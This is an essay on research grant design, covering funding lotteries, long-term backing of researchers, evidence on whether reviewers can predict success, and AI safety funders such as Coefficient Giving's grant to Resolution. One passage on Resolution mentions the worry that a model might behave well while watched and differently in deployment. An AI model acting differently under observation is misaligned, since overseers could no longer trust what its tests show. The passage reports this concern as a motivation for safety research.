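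Drawing lots after screening works only if reviewers can't tell which of the remaining proposals are better. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested something similar with 10,625 papers that a leading AI conference had rejected. If the organisers had accepted a tenth more papers each year by taking the rejected papers with the highest average scores, these would have ranked about 7 percentile points higher for citations after two years than papers drawn at random, and 11 points higher after three. So the scores still helped predict citations among rejected papers. But reviewers can judge a finished paper more easily than a plan. Wang also drew at random from all the rejected papers, whereas a grant lottery normally follows a screen.

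Wang also tested the idea behind the Volkswagen jury's wild card, that one enthusiast may see what the others miss. After adjusting for average score, Wang found that papers one reviewer liked far more than the rest of the panel did were cited about as often as papers drawn at random. This is some evidence against letting one judge overrule a panel, and so against part of the case for regranting. However, a regrantor may know things about an applicant that scores don't capture, and Wang measured average citations, which can hide a few exceptional successes.

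Another worry is that good odds attract weak applications. The British Academy's experience is mildly reassuring, since about 60 per cent of applicants have passed the screen in every round since the draw began, even as applications increased. But assessors now have nearly twice as many proposals to screen, and applicants as a group probably spend more time applying than before, unless the new process has almost halved the work per application.

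Critics also fear that applicants will put less thought into their ideas, an objection that the opinion article *Why can't we make research grant allocation systems more consistent?* describes as highly convincing. Gross and Bergstrom count the same drop in effort as a saving. It harms the research if applicants spend less time working out an experiment, but not if they spend less time rewording a budget justification. The survey of Australian applicants that Avin cites found no link between extra time spent on a proposal and its chance of winning.

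Lotteries can leave winners as well as losers without feedback. One grantee complained to Röbbecke and Simon that winners were not told whether they had been chosen by the jury or by lot, and wanted to know whether the idea could have won money elsewhere. A funder can easily fix part of this. Fang and Casadevall would send written criticism to applicants who fail the screen, since they need it most. New Zealand's council tells those who lose the draw that their proposal was "fundable but not funded". Such a letter could also reduce adverse selection, since the next funder could see from it that the applicant had lost by bad luck.

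Over half of the German grantees surveyed thought a grant won by lot might do less for their reputation, and 70 per cent feared that draws might let in weaker projects. Gerhard Fischerauer, a professor at Bayreuth, said his university had never treated a Volkswagen grant won by lot as second-rate. Simon thought this was mainly because the foundation was so well regarded, and that grants from a less well-known funder would have been received differently.

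### A tool for finding out what grants do

The trials provide the most evidence on who applies, who wins and what the process costs. They provide little evidence on results and almost none on breakthroughs, partly because results take time and partly because evaluators chose to study other things. The British Academy's grants last up to two years, so it extended its trial to 2028 to allow more time to follow their results. In *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment*, the statistician Adrian Barnett, who worked on the studies in New Zealand and at the British Academy, lists as one benefit of lotteries that they create a perfect randomised trial of funding. Funders can use that trial only if they also track the applicants who lost the draw.

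How well a lottery works as a randomized trial depends on its design. An open draw leaves a large group of losers who passed the same screen as the winners, while a tie-break draw leaves only a handful. A lottery held before review tests the effect of being invited to apply, because reviewers then choose among the people invited. The British Academy has the best opportunity to run a trial, since about 660 proposals would have entered the draw in its latest round, but a trial of £10,000 grants can't show much about the effects of larger ones.

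No alignment funder appears to have awarded grants by lot. Donor lotteries in effective altruism pool donors' money and draw lots to choose which donor allocates it, so they select the grantmaker rather than the grants. AISI could have used a draw in the UK's Alignment Project. If it had funded its favourite 40 of the 101 shortlisted proposals and drawn another 20 by lot from the remaining 61, it would still have made 60 grants, leaving 41 unfunded projects to compare with the 20 drawn. One round that size could detect only very large differences between those two groups, so AISI would have had to repeat the draw or pool results with other funders.

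The screen would be harder to design for alignment than for medicine. Reviewers who disagree about what counts as progress might still agree that a proposal is competent, and an open draw requires little more agreement than that. But if a proposal needs two votes out of three, as in New Zealand, an approach that only a minority believes in will rarely reach the draw. A funder could instead let each school of thought enter a fixed number of proposals. It would then have to decide whether reviewers who think a project would do harm may remove it.

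## Backing people for years with few conditions

Even funding lotteries require applicants to describe a project. Funders who back people think such descriptions are of little use in speculative research, because nobody can plan three years of work around an idea that may fail in the first month. They would rather find someone with good judgment, pay that person for years and let them choose their own problems.

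*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes a case that shows the appeal of backing people for years with few conditions. In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working, and advised him to drop it. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. Four years later the reviewers of his renewal wrote that they were glad he hadn't followed their advice, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Capecchi also recalled that his funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't found strong evidence in time. Scientists who took the same gamble and lost their laboratories are much harder to find, so we can't judge from this case how often it succeeds.

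### Why early failure has to be affordable

Manso, an economist, had already worked out in theory how to pay people to explore. As an invented example of the problem, suppose a researcher has two three-year periods to work in. A familiar method gives her a 50 per cent chance of a result worth 10 points in each period. A new method has a 20 per cent chance of working. If it works, it yields a result worth 20 points in each period. If it doesn't, she finds out in the first period and returns to the familiar method for the second.

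*familiar method: 5 + 5 = 10 points*

*new method: (0.2 × 20) + (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5) = 4 + 8 = 12 points*

The funder should want her to try the new method, but she would have only a 20 per cent chance of a result after three years, compared with 50 per cent if she played safe. If her funder renews only people with results, she has good reason to play safe.

In Manso's model, the funder should tolerate early failure and reward success later. The later reward keeps people from coasting. The funder also has to commit to this in advance, because it will often be tempted to give the money to somebody else once a person has failed. Frequent feedback helps too, since it lets people abandon bad ideas sooner.

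### Venture Research at BP

The physicist Donald Braben ran one of the purest versions of this approach, the Venture Research unit, which the oil company BP funded from 1980 to 1990 (or 1993, by some accounts). Braben wrote in Times Higher Education's *Peer review is not the best way to promote major breakthroughs* that he and his colleagues talked to applicants face to face instead of using peer review. They received some 10,000 proposals and supported about 40, nearly all of which mainstream agencies had rejected.

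In the method described in Times Higher Education's *Searching for credible heretics*, applicants write at most a page, only to start a conversation with two or three accomplished scientists. They have to explain the idea in general terms and say why the usual agencies are unlikely to support it. Times Higher Education's *We must ensure that fortune favours the 500* sets out Braben's plan for universities to run similar schemes. He wanted researchers to have no targets and no normal reviews for at least ten years. Applicants would not compete with each other, so a university could choose all of them or none. He expected most universities to find nobody in most years.

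The unit cost about £20 million, including overheads at BP and the universities. In a letter to The Times, Braben (2015) and several co-signatories credited the 37 groups the unit supported with at least 14 major discoveries. That would be a very high rate, nearly two discoveries for every five groups, at about £1.4 million per discovery. *Searching for credible heretics* counts at least 16 successes.

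Braben chose the groups, had spent years campaigning for the method, and compiled the list himself. No independent jury appears to have checked it, and the difference between 14 and 16 suggests that the total depends on what he counted. If specialists in each field accepted only five of the discoveries as major, the cost would rise to £4 million each, which a funder might still consider good value. Even the number of grantees is uncertain, since RAND's *Venture Research*, an outside description of the unit, counts only about 30 researchers and small teams.

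Braben's claim is more interesting than an ordinary list of successes because agencies had already rejected his applicants. Those rejections should have left him with a poor pool, so if he found even a few major discoveries in it, he probably saw something the agencies had missed. They also make it more plausible that the work would not have happened without his money, although a scientist rejected by one agency may win money from another the next year.

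Another funder would also have to find someone to do what Braben did. He admits in his letter that identifying people to lead such schemes will be difficult. University College London began a similar pilot in 2008, but Braben helped set it up, so it can't show whether the method works without him.

### The Howard Hughes investigators

A much better test comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private US funder of biomedical research that chooses "people, not projects". Universities nominate candidates, and most of the scientists in the study initially received five years of support. They could change direction freely. If the institute dropped them, it kept funding them for two more years while they looked for other support. A standard NIH grant, by contrast, usually lasted three to five years and paid for a specified project.

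The institute's first review was lenient. Azoulay and colleagues studied the renewals of 71 investigators and found that how much an investigator had published made no clear difference to whether they passed the first review, though it did matter at the second. The appointments were not permanent, and 28 of the 71 investigators had lost or given up theirs by the second review.

To measure the programme's effect, Azoulay and colleagues started with 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995. They had no list of the runners-up, so they substituted 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still relied mainly on NIH funding. They used each scientist's record to estimate their chance of being appointed by the institute, and gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the investigators. They dropped four investigators whose records were too strong to match and 45 prizewinners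 who had almost no chance of appointment. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes any fixed difference in talent.

The table shows how many more papers the investigators published than the comparison group. The last column gives the 95 per cent range implied by the study's standard errors.

| Papers | Gap before matching on past record | Gap after matching | Range |
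|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 39% | 13% to 73% |
| Most-cited 5% | 108% | 55% | 13% to 113% |
| Most-cited 1% | 162% | 97% | 23% to 215% |

The investigators published roughly twice as many of the most highly cited papers as similar scientists, although the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Matching removed about two-fifths of the gap in those papers, which shows how large a head start the investigators had.

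The investigators also published 35 per cent more "flops", meaning papers that did worse than their own least-cited paper from before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign of greater risk-taking. But by the same methods, the investigators' total output rose by about a quarter, so the chance that any one paper flopped rose by less than a tenth. Their choice of topics is better evidence of exploration, since they worked on newer topics and moved further from their earlier ones.

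The matching can't rule out that the selection committee recognised people who were about to branch out anyway. The investigators had been doing unusually well just before their appointments, which is when a committee would notice them. They may also have attracted better students. The 73 investigators trained 83 future winners of the early-career prizes, while the 393 prizewinners trained 90.

The study also can't separate the effect of freedom from the effect of money. The investigators had generous budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. The programme also gave them expert feedback and a long time horizon, and any of these might have produced most of the effect. Juries had picked both groups for their promise as people, so the study compares ways of supporting promising scientists and doesn't show whether choosing people works better than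 choosing projects.

Patience seems to have mattered. For the first three years after the appointments, the two groups performed about equally well. The investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years, so a funder that judged them after three would have concluded that the programme had no effect.

### Do longer grants make scientists bolder?

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to isolate the effects of a grant's length and size. They asked 4,175 professors at about 150 US institutions to imagine receiving an unexpected grant, and randomly varied its size from $100,000 to $2 million and its length from two to ten years. Each professor then chose the two most important changes the money would allow, from a list that included riskier projects, faster work and new directions.

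Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not untenured professors or professors on average. Myers and Tham estimate that doubling a grant's length would raise the share of tenured professors choosing riskier projects by about 7 percentage points relative to untenured professors. A young professor who faces a tenure decision in three years still faces it if her grant lasts for six. Longer grants also made both groups less concerned with speed.

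Changing a grant's length or size by a realistic amount, 15 to 30 per cent, shifted the professors' choices by only 1 or 2 percentage points. Larger grants led them to expand existing projects, and smaller ones made them slightly more inclined to take new directions.

When Myers and Tham asked professors to trade grant money for time, the professors valued an extra year at only about $50,000, on grants averaging nearly $800,000. The professors differed in how they valued money and time, so Myers and Tham think a grant's terms affect who applies more than how the winners work.

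The answers were about hypothetical money, and only about 3 per cent of the professors emailed completed the survey. They may also understate what a programme like Howard Hughes can do. One more grant changes little for a professor who already has a salary and other funding, but the institute offered its investigators generous budgets, feedback and a gradual end to funding if they failed. Still, the survey suggests that adding a year or two to grants may not be enough to get the same results.

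### Coefficient Giving's bet on Resolution

In alignment, the largest commitment of this kind is Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution, which the organisation announced in July 2026. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) puts this at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it began as a nonprofit. Resolution had launched only a month earlier, under the name Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*).

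Geoffrey Irving leads it. He was chief scientist at AISI and had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. Daniel Murfet, another founder, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. Other founders came from Timaeus and from the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project.

Resolution wants stronger reasons for confidence in a model than good behaviour in tests, because the model might behave well whenever its developers are watching and differently once it carries out long tasks in the world. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, the group hopes to find principled reasons to expect good behaviour to carry over to such tasks.

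One line of research is scalable oversight, which includes having AI systems debate each other so that a less capable judge can supervise them. Another uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study what models learn during training. Resolution expects the two to help each other. A debate method may be safe in theory if both systems play the best strategies, but that doesn't help if training never leads them there. Learning theory might show whether training does. Resolution admits that all of its research bets could fail.

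It also plans to automate much of the work with AI, and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. A few research directors will report to Irving but have wide freedom over their subjects, hiring and team culture. This applies the Howard Hughes idea inside an organisation, although the directors answer to a boss instead of an outside panel.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the funder's reasons for making larger and faster grants. It thinks AI could transform the world within a few years. It expects other donors to bring much more money, and organisations need time to grow before they can use it well. When it has high conviction in a team, it wants to "bet big from the start". These are reasons to spend quickly on people it trusts, but they don't explain why this research is likely to work, and in that respect Coefficient sounds like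 Braben.

The grant's conditions also fit this approach. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. None of the grant depends on a particular theorem or experiment. But Resolution plans to raise larger sums once it has shown success with partly automated research, so it will still be under pressure to produce results that donors can recognise.

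Alignment's urgency fits less well with backing people for years. Planck spent 20 years on thermodynamics, according to *Book review*, an essay on Braben's *Scientific Freedom*, and the Howard Hughes investigators took four or five years to pull ahead. Resolution thinks superintelligence might arrive in the next few years, and it is counting on automation and close contact among its researchers to speed up work that used to take much longer.

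### Six months at a time

An independent alignment researcher on a six-month grant works under very different conditions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes about five months to decide on applications in its main round, so to avoid a gap in income she would have to apply for her next grant about a month after starting work. With a funder that answers within a month, she would have about five months to produce something before applying.

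She might get a result by then from a small experiment on an existing model, but almost certainly not from work on a new theory of what makes an AI system an agent. She faces the same choice as the researcher in Manso's model, except that if the first period fails, she could lose her rent money as well as her research. The professors Myers and Tham surveyed weren't asked about this situation, since the shortest hypothetical grant lasted two years and they all had jobs.

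*Why I funded PIBBSS*, by a regrantor who helps run MATS, describes a similar problem in training programmes. MATS trains alignment researchers in ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension. He thinks that people who connect theory with experiments, and sometimes start new lines of research, ideally need 12 to 24 months. MATS also picks people who suit its established mentors, not people with original ideas. He isn't surprised that most of them become good at improving existing methods. This is one grantmaker's impression, and MATS may attract applicants who already prefer such work.

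He gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, because he thought large funders had moved towards applied work. He worried that PIBBSS was drifting the same way. Moving into mainstream interpretability might make PIBBSS easier to fund, but he thought the field needed a home for "weird ideas".

Nora Ammann, who had co-founded and led PIBBSS, gave a different reason for the change. After two years she wasn't entirely happy with its research. She had seen intriguing theories lead nowhere because nobody had found a way to test them against real systems, so she wanted theorists to work more closely with experiments. Both accounts could be true, since the same experiment will often suit a funder who wants early results and a scientist who wants to know whether she is wrong. A grantmaker who sees people leave theory for experiments can't assume that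 short grants caused the move.

Short grants can also be a good way to start. Manifund notes that Timaeus began as a planned six-month project, and three years later it became part of Resolution. But when a researcher has to live on one short grant after another, each application gives her another reason to choose a safe project.

### A shortage of proven people

Long-term support with few conditions works best for people who have already shown what they can do, and a young field has few of them. The Howard Hughes committee looked for scientists who had published a major paper independently of their former supervisors. Azoulay and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for less exceptional researchers. In alignment, Resolution calls the lack of experienced founders a bottleneck and admits that it may make the shortage worse by recruiting the same people as other organizations. It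 doesn't plan to hire researchers who still need much mentoring, and worries that this could reduce their opportunities.

One answer is to look for people who have proved themselves elsewhere. Murfet came from pure mathematics. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, 12 days after first speaking with him. The money is for setting up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving has also started Project Tailwind to look for people who could found ambitious new organisations, and expects to find many of them inside AI companies.

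Funding people who have succeeded in other fields widens the pool, but success in one field doesn't guarantee success in another. A Fields Medal is excellent evidence that someone can solve hard mathematical problems, but people in alignment still disagree about which problems are worth solving, so a brilliant newcomer could spend years on one that turns out not to matter.

Funders can also take chances on unproven people, as Braben was willing to do, and limit the cost of their mistakes. They could offer two or three years of support, regular criticism from experienced researchers and a lenient first review. They would choose wrongly more often than the Howard Hughes Medical Institute did, but they could stop paying after the second review. They could also copy the institute's soft landing. In Myers and Tham's survey, longer grants made only tenured professors bolder, so a young researcher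 without a secure job might take more risks if promised a year's pay after a failure than if given an extra year on the grant.

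## Can reviewers tell in advance which speculative projects will succeed?

Review panels, regrantors and talent scouts such as Donald Braben all claim some ability to recognise good research before anyone has done it. Supporters of lotteries doubt that any of them can do this well once the bad proposals have been removed. Most of the evidence comes from US medical research, and both sides use the same grants as evidence.

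### One set of grants, two conclusions

*Big Names or Big Ideas* (Danielle Li and Leila Agha, 2015) compared the review scores of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 with the papers, citations and patents that followed. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse had, on average, 7 per cent fewer papers, 15 per cent fewer citations and 19 per cent fewer high-impact papers. These associations remained after the study adjusted for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, institution and career stage, so the reviewers were not just rewarding good CVs.

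Fang and Casadevall base their case for lotteries on the same data. With Anthony Bowen, they looked only at the 102,740 grants in the top fifth and found that scores barely predicted productivity within that group.

Both findings can be true, because a weak link can show up clearly in the averages of a hundred thousand grants and still do little to help an official choose between two proposals. An agency that can fund only one application in ten also makes all its hard choices within that top fifth.

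Other research mostly supports the more sceptical reading. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites six studies that found no relationship between review rankings and later publication measures, and three that found a weak one. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau reviewed 52 published experiments on peer review at journals, conferences and funders. He concludes that reviewers are better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work, though he rejects the view that peer review is highly ineffective. He expects prediction to be hardest at the frontier of a field, because reviewers have to judge new knowledge by what they already know.

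Citations can also make review panels look better at predicting success than they are, because panelists belong to the same fields as the scientists who later decide what to cite. A panel could predict citations well just by sharing its field's tastes.

### What studies of funded projects miss

Li and Agha could not follow the applications that the NIH rejected, so they could not measure how well panels screen out weak proposals, which may be where panels show most of their skill.

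If scores had a correlation of 0.5 with the eventual value of the research across all applications (0 means the scores are useless and 1 means they are perfect), the correlation among the top fifth by score would be only about 0.26. The correlation falls because these proposals have similar scores, while luck and everything else the reviewers couldn't see vary as much as before. A correlation of 0.2 would shrink to less than 0.1, which is easy to mistake for no correlation.

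Exceptions to score-based funding make it even harder to tell how well scores predict success. If officials fund a few badly scored proposals because they know something good about them, those grants will do better than most proposals with similar scores would have. An evaluator who sees only funded grants will then conclude that low scores mean little.

Comparisons with rejected applicants can mislead in the other direction. Schweiger and colleagues describe a study in the biological and social sciences in which the best rejected applicants had higher citation impact than an equal number of winners. If "best" was decided by citations, this is very weak evidence that the reviewers chose badly. When a panel picks 100 people from 1,000, the top 100 of the 900 it rejected, chosen with hindsight, could beat the winners even if the panel had chosen quite well.

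Tests that include randomly chosen projects avoid both problems, but they are rare. In Wang's study of rejected AI conference papers, scores still predicted citations. The Volkswagen Foundation's comparison of jury picks and lottery winners was too small to be conclusive.

### How much do reviewers agree?

In *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 cancer research applications in panels modelled on the NIH's. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were essentially no more alike than scores for different applications.

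But all 25 applications had eventually won NIH funding, 16 of them at the first attempt and nine after revision. Reviewers might have disagreed about how to rank these applications even if they could easily have told them from typical proposals. ACX Grants, an open call, had a much more mixed set of applicants, and the scores of the five people who rated its biology proposals correlated at 0.55.

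Disagreement limits how well scores can predict anything. If reviewers make independent errors and any two of their scores correlate at *ρ*, then the average score of *k* reviewers can correlate with the value of the research at most at:

*√(kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))*

At *ρ* = 0.1, the limit is 0.32 for one reviewer, 0.5 for three and 0.73 for ten. Adding reviewers can therefore compensate for weak individual judgments, unless *ρ* is zero. The formula gives only an upper limit, because reviewers who share a blind spot can agree and all be wrong.

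### Low marks for novelty

An earlier paper, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl, 2016), tested the complaint that panels dislike new ideas. The researchers ran a real grant competition at a medical school and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, so they weren't simply favouring their own specialities.

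This is good evidence that novelty lowers an applicant's score. The study didn't follow the projects, so it doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong, and most very novel ideas may deserve a low score.

A study of the European Research Council, summarised by Schweiger and colleagues, found a bias against applicants with a history of high-risk research. The bias arose mainly in the first stage, when panel members read a brief project description and the applicant's CV. The Future of Life Institute and the UK's Alignment Project also made most of their rejections at this stage.

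Panels may also make less use of full proposals than applicants think. *Do Grant Proposal Texts Matter for Funding Decisions?* (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024) reports an experiment with the Dutch Research Council on a competition for early-career grants of €800,000. Half of the panellists, chosen at random, saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, while the others saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary. The full text made no detectable difference to how panellists ranked the applicants.

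A paragraph can convey the main idea, so the panellists may still have judged the research as well as the person. The experiment also doesn't show that either group ranked the applicants correctly. But it does make long applications hard to justify. According to Schweiger and colleagues, scientists take 25 to 50 days to write a proposal, or 100 to 500 days of work for every project funded.

### What a little skill is worth

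Even a weak ability to predict success can be worth using. Suppose scores and values both follow a bell curve and correlate at *r*. On average, a project whose score is one standard deviation above the mean will then have a value *r* standard deviations above the mean. The top tenth of projects by score have an average score 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 60 per cent have an average of 0.644. So a funder who can pay for a tenth of the applicants can expect:

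*funding the top 10%: r × 1.755*

*drawing lots among the top 60%: r × 0.644*

| Correlation *r* | Top 10% by score | Lottery among the top 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

At *r* = 0.2, a typical project chosen by score would be better than about 64 per cent of all applications, and a typical project chosen by lot would be better than about 55 per cent. The lottery gives up almost two-thirds of the benefit of the reviewers' skill, but the loss is small when they have little skill. A funder might accept it in return for shorter applications or a control group.

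The formula assumes that scores are as informative at the top of the range as at the bottom. If reviewers can only screen out weak proposals, as Boudreau's review suggests, ranking has less of an advantage over a lottery. If scores above the lottery's cut-off carry no information, ranking and the lottery do equally well.

Funders of speculative research don't expect a bell curve of values, though. They hope that a few projects will be worth more than all the others together. To model this, let the logarithm of value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation *σ* of 2. The best 1 per cent of projects then hold 37 per cent of the total value, and the best tenth hold 76 per cent. If scores correlate at *r* with the logarithm of value, and the funder considers the top fraction *p* of applicants, the average project in that group is worth this many times the average application:

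*Φ(rσ − z) / p*

Here *z* is the cut-off score, 1.28 for the top tenth and −0.25 for the top 60 per cent, and *Φ* gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. At *r* = 0.2, the top tenth are worth 1.89 times the average application and the lottery winners 1.24 times. So reviewers with very modest skill would get about 50 per cent more value than a lottery from the same budget.

That is a strong argument for ranking, but it assumes that reviewers can also recognise exceptional projects. Suppose 1,000 applications include ten breakthroughs. If breakthroughs look strange and each has only a 5 per cent chance of reaching the top 100, ranking will fund one every two rounds on average. If half of them pass a lenient screen along with about 600 other applications, a lottery for 100 grants will fund about 0.8 per round. The lottery then funds more breakthroughs than ranking does, even if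 the reviewers rank all the ordinary projects correctly.

Li and Agha's results count against this pessimistic case, since grants with better scores produced more papers and more high-impact papers. But standard NIH grants are usually based on preliminary results, which an applicant with a strange new idea may not have. Nobody has measured *r* for the most unusual proposals, which matter most here.

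### Letting one reviewer, or all the applicants, decide

If averaging reviewers' scores keeps strange ideas from being funded, a funder can give some weight to disagreement instead. Denmark's Villum Foundation set up the Villum Experiment in 2017 for unorthodox ideas in science and engineering. Reviewers don't know who the applicants are, and the foundation has let each reviewer use a special vote to fund one proposal whatever the others think.

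It's unclear how much that vote has mattered. Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider (2025), in *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review*, analysed 2,041 applications from the first five rounds and describe funding as depending solely on the ranking of combined scores, with no discussion among reviewers. Ranking this way favours proposals that everyone likes fairly well, which the special vote is meant to counteract. The foundation could publish the outcomes of projects funded on one reviewer's vote alongside the outcomes of those funded on their scores.

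Wang found that papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer were no more likely to be well cited, which is some reason to doubt lone enthusiasts. But those reviewers risked nothing by being enthusiastic, and a reviewer with only one vote may save it for a project they have thought hard about.

If panels predict success partly from an applicant's record, blind review will make their predictions less accurate as well as fairer. It also doesn't guarantee equal results. Madsen and colleagues found a small gap between men's and women's success rates, mostly in the life sciences, which disappeared once they accounted for differences in field and experience.

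The Volkswagen Foundation has tried having applicants review each other's proposals. In its 2024 call for projects in the humanities and social sciences, a panel and the applicants separately assessed the same 140 proposals, and the foundation agreed to fund both groups' choices. *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation*, by Stafford, Butters and colleagues, reports that the panel chose 11 proposals and the applicants chose 10, but they agreed on only three.

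The two groups agreed more than this small overlap suggests. If both had chosen at random, they would have shared fewer than one proposal on average, and the chance of sharing three or more would have been about 3 per cent. When so few proposals win, two rankings that correlate at 0.5 would typically share about three winners, because small differences in ranking decide which proposals are funded.

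Having applicants review each other's proposals gives a funder many more reviewers, all of whom know the call for proposals, but they may mark down their rivals. A funder can penalise marks that differ greatly from the rest, but this also discourages honest reviewers from backing an idea that the others have misunderstood. Applicants in alignment might also favour their own school of thought, in which case proposals from the largest school would win.

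### Judging AI safety proposals

The most direct evidence on AI safety comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), a test of AI models that also measured how well researchers agree with each other. Ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in the field, judged proposals that an AI model had written. Four reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

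Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. Afterwards, overall agreement was slightly lower, at 49 per cent, but it rose to 68 per cent among judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence. The discussions may therefore have helped researchers recognise when their judgment was reliable, but this is uncertain because the 68 per cent comes from only 65 comparisons.

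Averaging two reviewers' original scores, as most panels do, produced no improvement. This gives funders some reason to let reviewers talk to each other and a stronger reason to ask them how confident they are.

Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 37 per cent of them, somebody had misread the proposal, the text or the task was unclear, or a reviewer didn't know about earlier work. A meeting can fix many of these. In another 44 per cent, the reviewers made different predictions, for example about how widely a technique would work, or disagreed about how much importance, novelty and ease of execution should count. More careful reading won't settle those disputes. A funder that wants to use disagreement could clear up the misreadings first, then let a reviewer champion a proposal if the remaining dispute is about what will work.

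The reviewers in TASTE don't seem to have shared the medical reviewers' dislike of novelty. These researchers tended to prefer proposals that leading AI models rated as more novel, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.51. They also leaned towards proposals that the models rated as harder to carry out. But all the proposals were for short experimental projects, so we can't infer how they would treat a radical new theory.

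To test AI models, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77 per cent of the time. Because they removed the close calls, a grantmaker choosing between two good proposals should expect less agreement.

The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time. The other 18 did no better than chance. With so few pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, and if all 19 guessed independently, there would be roughly a two in five chance that at least one scored as high as Fable 5. But Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it was allowed to reason for longer, which suggests that it was doing more than guessing.

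Newer models did not do better. Nine of the models that performed at chance level came out after Fable 5, including Anthropic's own Opus 5. For now, a funder shouldn't let a model choose between applicants.

However, models can already write plausible proposals. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for a research fellowship, without telling the selectors. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. If anyone can produce an average proposal in minutes, reviewers can learn less about an applicant from a competent proposal than they used to.

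### Agreement is not success

The TASTE percentages measure agreement with the preferences of ten researchers, so even a score of 100 per cent would not show that anybody can predict which safety research will succeed. Baig and colleagues chose agreement as their measure because progress on many safety questions is hard to verify. But the ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, where they may have picked up similar views, and they could all be wrong about the same things.

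They also had only ten minutes per proposal, with 90 minutes for all 15 and another hour for discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong summary of *TASTE* thought that neither the people nor the models had been given enough to form a considered opinion. The conditions weren't good, but they were realistic, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators had about nine minutes per proposal.

Tests of applicants have the same limitation. The training programme MATS tests applicants' research taste. Among the 393 people covered by MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 47 per cent of those in the top band were later ranked in the selection process, compared with 12 per cent of those in the lowest band. This shows that two parts of the selection process roughly agree, but not that high scorers went on to do better research.

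*TastyBench* instead tests whether models can predict how quickly papers will collect citations. Those citations at least come after the prediction. But an alignment method can collect citations because it is easy to build on, even while researchers who worry about much more capable systems think it won't lead to anything useful.

Opinions of a research idea can change a lot once someone carries it out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea for language research, which came from either an expert or an AI model. Reviewers who didn't know which was which then judged the finished projects. Scores for the AI model's ideas fell significantly more from the scores given beforehand than scores for the experts' ideas did. The original reviewers had been impressed by features of the AI ideas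 that didn't hold up in the experiments.

### The trial that would settle it

A funder could measure reviewers' skill by awarding some of its grants by lottery. Several reviewers would first score every competent proposal independently and record how confident they were. The funder would then draw winners from the whole range of scores, including proposals that most reviewers disliked. It could give highly rated proposals a better chance, as long as it recorded the odds and corrected for them later. Years afterwards, judges who didn't know the scores would assess what each project had produced.

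Because the draw would include low-scoring projects, their results would show how well reviewers predict success, which is hard to measure from funded grants alone. If the funder also followed the applicants who lost the draw, comparing them with the winners at each score level would show where a grant makes the most difference.

The trial would need about 194 funded projects to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, and about 780 to detect a correlation of 0.1. The Alignment Project funded 60, enough to reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.36 or more, so several funders would have to pool their results. Even then, they would learn only whether reviewers can predict ordinary success, because breakthroughs are too rare for any trial of this size to show whether reviewers can spot them.

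In alignment, the funder would also have to choose the later judges from rival schools and report each school's verdicts separately, because reviewers' scores might predict one school's judgments of progress but be unrelated to another's. If so, no single value of *r* would describe the reviewers' skill.

Researchers could start on a smaller scale with the 50 proposals in TASTE, which already have expert scores. Projects in the fellowship they were modelled on last four months and get up to $15,000 a month for computing, so carrying out all 50 would cost at most $3 million for computing, plus salaries. The study would test the experts' choices against results instead of against each other, though it would detect only a fairly strong correlation, of about 0.39 or more.

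## Many small grants or a few large ones?

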